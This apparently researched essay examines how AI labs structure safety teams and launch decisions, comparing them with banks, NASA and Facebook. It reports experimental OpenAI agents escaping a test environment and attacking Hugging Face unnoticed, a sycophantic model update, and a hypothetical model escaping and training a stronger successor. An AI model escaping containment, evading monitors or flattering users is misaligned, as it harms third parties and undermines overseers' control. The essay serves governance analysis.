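Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Kaplan told Time magazine that he didn't think it would help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. The company also wrote that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it couldn't reach the highest levels of security without government help.

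Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an early draft and told Time that the move away from fixed thresholds could let danger build up gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Another objection is that Anthropic removed its promise to pause for situations where competitors are close behind, which is when the promise is most valuable because a company least wants to keep it.

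A footnote to Anthropic's old promise allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI has a similar exception, but it must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's new condition goes further, since having a close competitor is enough to release it from the commitment to delay, even if that competitor is careful.

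The rewrite kept the Responsible Scaling Officer but probably weakened the safety staff below him. Under the old policy, an evaluator who found that a model had crossed a threshold could point to a rule requiring particular safeguards. Under the new one, the same finding leads to a discussion about how far ahead Anthropic is and how bad the risk would be. Evaluators know the model well but have no special knowledge of Anthropic's competitors, so executives can more easily disagree with them. Executives can still choose to wait without a rule requiring it, as Amodei did when he postponed a training run.

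### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company runs early-warning tests to find out when a model is approaching one. Staff then prepare a response plan and a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

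In the February 2025 version, a model that had reached one of these levels could not become generally available until an "appropriate corporate governance body" had judged its safety case adequate. Its examples of such bodies included the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. The September 2025 version extended safety-case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

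On paper, Google's councils have more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because a council can stop a launch by rejecting the safety case. But Google didn't specify how a council votes, which council handles which model or what happens if senior executives disagree with a council. The councils are made up of insiders, and neither version describes a way for safety staff to appeal to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

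The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 rules and later agreements with the attorneys general. It uses Anthropic's May 2025 procedure because the rewrite mainly changed when the company must pause.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators, sometimes with outsiders | Evaluators, including the Frontier Red Team | Evaluators, sometimes with outsiders |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff who review the findings | Staff who prepare the safety case |
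| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A company council |
| Who can delay | The advisory group, until leaders go ahead without it; the board's safety committee | Chief executive or officer | The council |
| Who can veto | Chief executive; the board's safety committee | Chief executive or officer | The council |
| Appeal to the board | No special route for the advisory group, but the board can reverse decisions | The officer must report serious violations | None described |

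Ordinary evaluators have no veto at any of the three companies. They have influence because the people above them can't follow the procedure without test results. An evaluator who needs another week can therefore delay a launch only if a manager is willing to say the report isn't ready.

### What happened to testing time

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is the clearest case of managers keeping to a launch date. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had about a week for the tests required under the new Preparedness Framework, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One employee said the company had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said the tests were sufficient but the team didn't want to work that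 way again.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and lacked time to check their results, and that a later analysis found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. In the system card, which OpenAI published about three months after the launch, evaluators put the model's persuasiveness just inside the "medium" category, and the rules at the time allowed OpenAI to release a medium-risk model. So OpenAI doesn't seem to have released a model that its published rules prohibited, but staff had very little time to check this before the launch.

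In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's models now often had days instead of months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3, a newer model, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI responded that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance of speed and thoroughness. METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before the model's release.

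Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so less time doesn't always mean worse testing. But the search for a danger that nobody has thought of is hard to automate. Version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI published a few days after the Financial Times report, makes automated tests the standard for every covered model, with longer investigations if the advisory group asks for them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the new version clearly better than the old one but complained that its sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Without such a standard, an evaluator can't easily prove that a week was too short.

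Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with nearly anything they said. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their advice was not binding, and the company launched the update because its standard tests and trials with users looked good. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been a mistake and said it would in future let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics looked good.

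The effect of these rules also depends on what a company counts as a launch. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety report only several weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. A company can more easily satisfy rules that apply at "general availability" if many people can use a model before the company considers it generally available.

The frameworks would not have revealed the one-week deadline or the testers' doubts. They establish who has authority, but not whether anyone dares to use it. If OpenAI's advisory group never recommended against a launch, its members might be timid, or product teams might have learned to fix problems before the group saw them. Employees can judge this better because they can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation.

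Even people who follow the rules can misjudge a model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and that this takes about 20 per cent more compute. This requirement is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on someone first recognising a danger.

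### Legal protection for employees who speak up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives safety staff a way to raise concerns outside the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's general approach as letting companies design their own risk practices and disclose evidence about them, while giving public bodies powers to check their claims. Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

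The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports, as OpenAI's old exit agreements might have done. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate.

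Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. In effect, this gives safety staff a legal route to the board, which the companies' own launch procedures mostly lack. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

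SB 53's whistleblower protection is limited. A pre-training researcher who notices a danger might not count as safety staff under the law, though California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report legal violations. SB 53 doesn't list journalists or private research groups among the people to whom staff can report. OpenAI's chief executive wouldn't violate the company's framework by rejecting the advisory group's recommendation, because the framework gives him that power. Staff can also identify fewer violations when a company's framework is vague. An evaluator who had only a week for tests, for example, might have nothing to report unless the company had promised more time.

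Since September 2026, OpenAI researchers have also had a written procedure for reporting models that behave in unintended ways. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The procedure helps a researcher whose manager does not want to hear about a problem, but it helps less if the senior leaders want to avoid a delay.

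SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. Audits could help employees who don't want to become whistleblowers. If an auditor asks for the test results and the dates decision-makers received them, an evaluator can hand over a record without accusing anybody. How much this helps will depend on whether auditors examine how the company made its decision or only whether it filed the right documents.

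### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside researchers working inside a company could also strengthen its safety staff by confirming the staff's findings and taking them to the board. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November provide much less.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
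|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

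Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms for the pilot. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It can request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

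That last term matters most for the balance of power inside OpenAI. The committee can halt a launch, but it needs to know why it should, and this term gives it a source of information that executives don't control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. According to terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

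Assessors have much less freedom to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before talking substantively, Head Topics reports. An OpenAI evaluator who thinks a manager has buried a result therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

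Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company has so much control over access and staff. It also notes that outsiders had little time after the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent a total of six days on site. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. A four-month stay is a considerable improvement.

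The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired also objected. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he saw outside assessors bargaining over small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise", according to Head Topics. Both have a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support them on this point, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

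thezvi welcomes the assessments but points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They will mostly study models, while many of the disputes over launches concern what people did with the results. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

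## Evidence from banks, spaceflight and social media on independent safety staff

Frontier labs are too young and publish too little to show whether safety staff do better in their own department or inside the teams whose work they check. Among older organisations, banks provide the best statistics, NASA the most thorough investigation, and Facebook the closest comparison to an AI company.

### A department of its own or a desk in the team

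Suppose an evaluator finds, four days before a launch, that a new model will help with dangerous biology if the user splits the request into harmless-looking parts. If she works in a separate safety department, her manager has no launch target, so she can report the problem without harming her career. But she may have received the model only a week earlier, and product staff may say she doesn't understand how customers will use it.

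If she worked inside the product team, she might have noticed the problem a month earlier and fixed it with an engineer at the next desk. But the manager who writes her performance review would need the launch to happen, and she would be asking friends to delay something they had worked on for months.

Separate safety staff can object freely because they don't answer to the people they check, but colleagues may ignore them or tell them things too late. Embedding safety staff in the teams they check takes away that independence, but it helps them know the work and act early. OpenAI moved towards embedding when it put safety and research under one executive.

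Even a separate risk department has to decide how closely to work with the business. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of chief risk officers in banks, found that they differed on what it meant to be a partner of the business. Some wanted an influential expert voice in important decisions. Others wanted the bank to include risk in how it measured performance. Executives can ignore an adviser more easily than a performance measure that affects their bonus, but a risk officer who helps set that measure becomes part of the system that pays people to take risks.

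### Risk managers in the financial crisis

A trader can earn bonuses for years by taking risks that seldom go wrong, then lose a fortune when one does. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined whether banks with strong risk managers suffered less from such risk-taking. They used the annual reports and regulatory filings of 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78 per cent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

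For each year from 1994 to 2009, they recorded six things about each company:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, someone in charge of risk across the whole company
- whether this person was an executive officer
- whether this person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking and finance
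- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

They combined the six items into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that captures the most variation in the data. This meant they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year (12 or 13 days). This loss averaged 4.7 per cent across the sample.

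Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher had about 11 per cent less tail risk, and its return on assets was higher by 89 per cent of the average for those years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of the effects they found for the crisis years.

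It is less clear what the risk managers prevented. The riskier mortgage-backed securities were at the centre of the crisis, and the largest banks held disproportionately many of them. Once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for this, they found no statistically significant relation between a bank's score and its holdings of these securities. Without that adjustment, banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer.

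Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 5 to 13 per cent lower tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical model. At an average bank, this would reduce the typical loss on a very bad day from 4.7 per cent to between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent, which is useful but not enough to make a bank safe.

### Did risk managers make banks safer?

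Cautious banks may both hire powerful risk managers and take fewer risks, in which case the risk managers might make no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. They also used the previous year's index to predict the current year's risk.

A bank that becomes more cautious could still cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for changes in risk management that were unrelated to a bank's appetite for risk. Risk management scores had risen across the industry after the Russian financial crisis of 1998 and a 1999 law that let American banks enter new businesses. For each bank, they calculated the average rise between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size, and used it to predict the bank's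 own score in later years. Banks with higher predicted scores also had lower tail risk and did better in the 2007–08 financial crisis.

This works only if the rise at similar banks affected a bank's risk solely through its own risk management. That assumption is plausible, but nobody can prove it, because banks of similar size may also have copied each other's business plans or faced the same regulators. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are important in practice, and they conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't account for the whole result.

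The index is also a poor guide to the choice between separate and embedded staff, because none of the six items records whom the risk officer reports to. It mostly measures rank, pay and the board's attention. The pay figures are partly guesswork because companies had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in about a fifth of cases. For most of the others, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest salary.

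Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the quality of the board's oversight, while higher profits were associated mainly with the risk officer's relative pay. If the same is true of AI companies, a board committee that meets often and understands the models may do more to prevent a disaster than a well-paid head of safety. But in comparisons of each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure on its own was significantly related to tail risk.

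Banks also seemed slow to learn. Those with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade, and they did not improve it faster. A company that has just had a bad accident may therefore be less likely to reform than its competitors expect.

### Risk officers required by law

After the crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. Because the law forced some banks to make these changes, researchers had a better test of cause and effect.

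Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019). They compared the change in risk at banks that had to add a risk committee or risk officer with the change at banks that already had them. They also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither method showed that a committee or an officer reduced risk, and one gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but not because of the new committees or officers.

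This qualifies the earlier study without contradicting it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong risk management was, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly measured whether certain posts and committees existed. They also defined the posts more narrowly, counting only executives with "risk" in their title. Their results apply to banks near the two thresholds, and a real effect could be hard to detect in so few banks. A bank that reluctantly appoints a risk officer to satisfy the law may also give that person little to do.

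Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017) found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, and that these banks' holdings of new, complex derivatives then rose sharply. The sociologists suggest that risk officers encouraged this because they wanted to maximise profit for a given amount of risk, and derivatives helped the bank get close to the permitted limit. Pernell says in an American Sociological Association press release that having a risk officer may also have made other managers less careful.

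Banks can hold more derivatives without losing money on them, so this doesn't prove that risk officers made banks less safe. But both mechanisms could operate in a lab. A head of safety might come to see the job as getting each model as close to a danger threshold as the rules allow. Researchers who know the company has a famous safety team may also stop looking for problems themselves, much as some researchers interviewed by Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan left product teams to deal with harms.

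Some later evidence is more encouraging. *Risk governance*, another study of US banks, found significantly better performance at banks whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, which involve deciding how much risk to take. It also linked these practices to tail risk. Like most of this research, it reports associations.

### NASA's safety offices before Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers never obtained them. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

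The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's culture and structure for the accident as much as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. The board found that the shuttle program's safety staff often accepted critical risks without any analysis to justify them, even when they had the tools to do that analysis. They seldom used their right to object, although NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble.

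The board attributed part of the problem to how safety work was funded. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their funding was tied to the programs they oversaw. The commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 wanted a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA opened an office at headquarters that July, but its head didn't get that authority, and safety work elsewhere still relied on other programs and centres for funding.

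In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits government agencies for Congress, warned that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. A safety manager who wanted an expensive test might therefore have to ask for money from the program that the test would delay. NASA never centralised the funding. Under a 1996 contract, NASA moved much of the responsibility for safety to a private company, and it dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. In 1999 another review found that the safety organisation was still not independent enough.

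Greater independence alone might not have saved Columbia. The Debris Assessment Team, which studied the foam strike during the flight, had good leadership and the right expertise, but its assignment was vague and it had little direct contact with the managers running the mission. The board called this the "single most compelling reason" for the poor communication. A safety department with its own budget can have just as little contact with the people making decisions.

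### The technical authority and what followed

A year before the Columbia accident, a NASA task force proposed that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" to every launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the idea imperfect but agreed that independent safety staff need the power to stop preparations for a flight, or to step in after launch if something looks wrong.

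The board also wanted a technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", according to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now. A waiver is permission to fly even though something doesn't meet a requirement. Program managers, who had a schedule to keep, had been able to grant waivers themselves. Headquarters would fund the technical authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A separate safety organisation would have authority over safety staff at every level.

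At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive can accept the remaining risk of a launch, which is roughly like a program manager granting a waiver.

The board expected resistance inside NASA to the changes it recommended. It also had no confidence that vigilance after the accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, Graham Warwick reported for Flightglobal. NASA added independent engineering capacity and changed how it managed missions. An outside group judged that it had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, according to BTW Media. Discovery flew in July 2005 and lost another large piece of foam, so NASA stopped flights again to redesign part of the tank.

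Before the next launch, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted not to fly because they worried about foam from another part of the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Neither official appealed, and the flight went well. Safety staff had mostly been silent before Columbia's last flight. The new arrangement brought their objection to the person in charge, who had to take responsibility for rejecting it, though it did not give them a veto.

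The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the program's first 113 flights. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 flights in a row without a disaster would have been (111/113)²², or about two in three.

### Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook's Civic Integrity team worked on elections and on the company's influence in politically fragile countries such as Myanmar. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook began to disperse the team's roughly 300 members. Heath reported in *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*, citing internal memos, that the members would join teams in a larger organisation, Central Integrity, under vice president Guy Rosen.

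Frances Haugen, who had worked on the team and later leaked thousands of internal documents, said this was when she realised she needed help from outside the company. She saw the breakup as a betrayal, because staff had given up a great deal to protect the election and, in her view, the company had not kept its word to them. Rosen told TIME that the company had not disbanded the team but had integrated it into a larger group so that methods developed for elections could help with other subjects, such as health.

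Rosen's reason is sensible, since Facebook was also dealing with false claims about COVID-19 at the time and much of the same software could find both kinds of post. The staff moved to a central integrity group, not to product managers, so this wasn't a simple move from separate to embedded safety. But Facebook gave up a group with a single purpose and its own leaders. Staff who had worked full-time on elections might now have to argue for that work against health, fraud and Central Integrity's other work.

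Critics later connected the reorganization with Facebook's decision to relax its safeguards after the vote. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, reproduced by Vote Smart, US senators wrote that Facebook had turned off election safeguards because it feared they could limit growth, and criticised it for disbanding the team and moving its members elsewhere in the company. Facebook rejected the claim that it was responsible for the mob attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and said it had relaxed the measures gradually.

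Nobody can tell whether the safeguards would have lasted longer if the team had stayed together. Facebook had designed some of them to be temporary, and the same executives could have ordered both the relaxation of the safeguards and the breakup of the team because they thought the emergency was over. The timing is still worrying, because Facebook was reassigning the people best placed to object at about the same time as it relaxed the safeguards.

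Some of the technical work lasted much longer than the organisation chart, but executives can still remove a safeguard that is built into a product. In the years after the 2016 election, Facebook began using machine learning to identify probable hoaxes and limit their spread. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that Meta, as the company is now called, turned this system off in the United States.

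### The three lines model

Many banks and other large companies try to combine embedded and separate staff through the "three lines" model, formerly called "three lines of defence". The first line consists of operating staff, who take risks as part of their work and are responsible for managing them. The second consists of specialists in risk, legal compliance or security, who set standards, advise and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

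Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In his version, research and product teams are the first line, a risk management team supported by specialists such as lawyers is the second, and internal auditors are the third. He argues that the model would help companies find risks that nobody is managing, make their existing precautions more effective and give the board better information.

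The table applies the model to the kinds of staff in a frontier lab. The placement of the different safety teams is an interpretation.

| Line | At a bank | At a frontier lab | An example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Traders and lending staff | Pre-training and product teams, with the alignment and safeguards staff who work on their models | Training a model to refuse dangerous requests |
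| Second | Chief risk officer and staff | Dangerous-capability evaluators and a central risk team | Testing whether the refusals work |
| Third | Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Checking whether the evaluators tested the version that customers got |

Embedding safety staff is less dangerous under this model because they are no longer the only check. The model also suggests that Jared Kaplan's two roles at Anthropic, in research and as Responsible Scaling Officer, should go to different people. Internal auditors could check whether a lab follows its own safety practices, which OpenAI's outside assessors mostly won't do at first.

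In a second paper from 2023, *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett adds that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. He acknowledges that audit costs money and slows work down, and that there is little empirical evidence for its supposed benefits.

In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. An AI lab could have all three lines in place and still have the same problem.

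### How far the comparison holds

Banks can measure many of their failures. Loans go bad every month and share prices move every day, so Ellul and Yerramilli could calculate tail risk for 72 companies each year. A lab trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has no such record. It can count near misses, such as agents that escape a test environment, but these may reveal little about a new model with different abilities.

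This also limits what labs can borrow from engineering. Rismani and colleagues describe a standard method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list everything a system has to do and every way it could go wrong. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detectability, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, and any score for the likelihood of an unprecedented disaster is close to a guess. Engineers also used the method on the space shuttle, so using it does not ensure that managers act on the results.

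The same researchers describe another method, system theoretic process analysis, which doesn't need probabilities. Engineers map who controls what and what information they get back, then look for actions that would be unsafe if they came late, went wrong or didn't happen. In a lab, they might ask what happens if a monitor detects a misbehaving agent while the engineer who can stop it is asleep. This method seems to suit new models better, because a team can find a broken connection between people without knowing how likely it is to cause harm.

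Banks and AI companies also differ in regulation. A bank's risk officer can tell traders that government examiners will inspect their positions and that the law limits how much the bank may borrow. Even with this support, banks came close to collapse in 2008. Safety staff at AI companies have fewer laws to cite and fewer officials who could check their claims.

The most important difference is that much of AI safety is still research. A bank's risk managers can read a trader's positions from the bank's records, though complex positions are hard to value. Alignment researchers often have to invent their measurements, which takes unfinished models, large amounts of compute and frequent conversations with the people training the models. If a lab moved these researchers to a distant department to make them independent, they could end up like the Debris Assessment Team, with the right expertise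 but no connection to the decision.

This argument doesn't apply equally to everyone who works on safety. Alignment researchers gain the most from being close to model training. Evaluators also need early access to models, but a lab can give them that and still let someone outside research set their budget and decide their promotions. NASA failed to give its safety offices that independence. Auditors don't need to be as close to the technical work as either group, because they can establish when evaluators received a model, what the evaluators reported and who overruled them without knowing how to align a superintelligent model.

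## What changed after reorganizations and incidents in 2026

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to the people who train its models. In July, its AI agents attacked another company. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work and said they had moved people and computing power to safety. Comparing each company before and after these events roughly tests whether safety teams gain power when a company suddenly needs them.

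A change made before the attack can't have been a response to it. OpenAI had already changed its main reporting lines by the time the attack became public, and it later changed how it trains models.

### OpenAI's reorganizations from February to July

Early in 2026, a person familiar with OpenAI's research said that original work was hard to do there and that life outside the central teams was "increasingly political", according to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Safety staff also remembered the Superalignment team. Fortune (2024) reported that executives had routinely refused that team's requests for computing power.

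In February OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded another safety-related team, Mission Alignment, after 16 months. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an unofficial history of the company, calls it the successor to Superalignment. Mission Alignment would have started around October 2024, about five months after Superalignment closed, so it was a successor only in a loose sense. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", a new post with undefined responsibilities.

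Sam Altman then told staff that he had given up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". The Information reported this but gave the day only as Tuesday. It was probably 24 March, because SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026) mocked the decision on Thursday 26 March.

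Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* reports that security went to Greg Brockman, the company's president, and safety went to Mark Chen. SiliconSnark calls Chen the chief risk officer, perhaps because of the abbreviation CRO, but he is the chief research officer. A chief risk officer would have no models to deliver, whereas Chen was responsible for the research that safety staff might want to restrain.

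Safety staff may not have lost much of Altman's time, since a chief executive busy raising money can be a poor supervisor. Chen also knew the models better than Altman did. But when the safety and research teams wanted the same chips, the head of research would now be the first to decide who got them.

In July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. His work had included the preparedness evaluations that OpenAI was arguing about a month later. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

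PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo, obtained by Wired, in which Chen gave his reasons. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also told Wired that safety work had to be part of developing frontier models.

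Chen was right that a separate safety department has less time to learn about each model when models arrive more often. But he took the faster pace as given and proposed to help safety staff keep up. He could also have proposed fewer launches, and six weeks later OpenAI was slowing down.

The July reorganization was not a response to the attack, though critics often mention the two together. Wired published its report on the reorganization on 10 July, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion around 14 July, going by the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the attack.

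### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team at the end of July. On 18 August the company replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

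Headlines overstate the disagreement between the two sides. Senior staff now divide the work by subject, and OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The work continues, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

Sources disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI answered that Jain does, but Jain is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work. Engadget reported in July that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier that year. The statement Constantin quotes names only Jain and doesn't mention that post.

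This could matter for risks that involve more than one subject. Suppose a model is fairly good at breaking out of test environments and at improving other models, but not alarming at either. The cyber specialist and the self-improvement specialist might each report a moderate result. A single team that ran both tests would be more likely to combine the results and ask whether the model could escape and then use stolen chips to train a more capable version of itself. But a cyber evaluator who works beside security engineers may learn sooner how a model could escape in practice.

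A staff list and a budget would resolve much of the disagreement between OpenAI and the Financial Times about preparedness. OpenAI's description is fair if preparedness still has a manager, its own money and people who meet to compare results, but the Financial Times's is closer if it is only a label for work by people in several other teams.

### The attack and the pause in training

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told the company.

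On 7 August, another model, Astra, did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and had used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them itself to find weaknesses. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's summary: "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

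OpenAI continued smaller training jobs and evaluations during the pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest run on 28 August. It introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying it couldn't rule out the highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI said it had strengthened Astra's safeguards and added monitoring in those weeks.

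OpenAI's figures also suggest that most of the chips it took from Astra went to other models. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), Astra's allocation of graphics processing units fell by 59.2 per cent, but other models received about 85 per cent of what it lost, and the total barely changed. If Astra had started with 1,000 chips, it would have lost 592, with about 503 going to other models and 89 left for everything else, including any new safety work.

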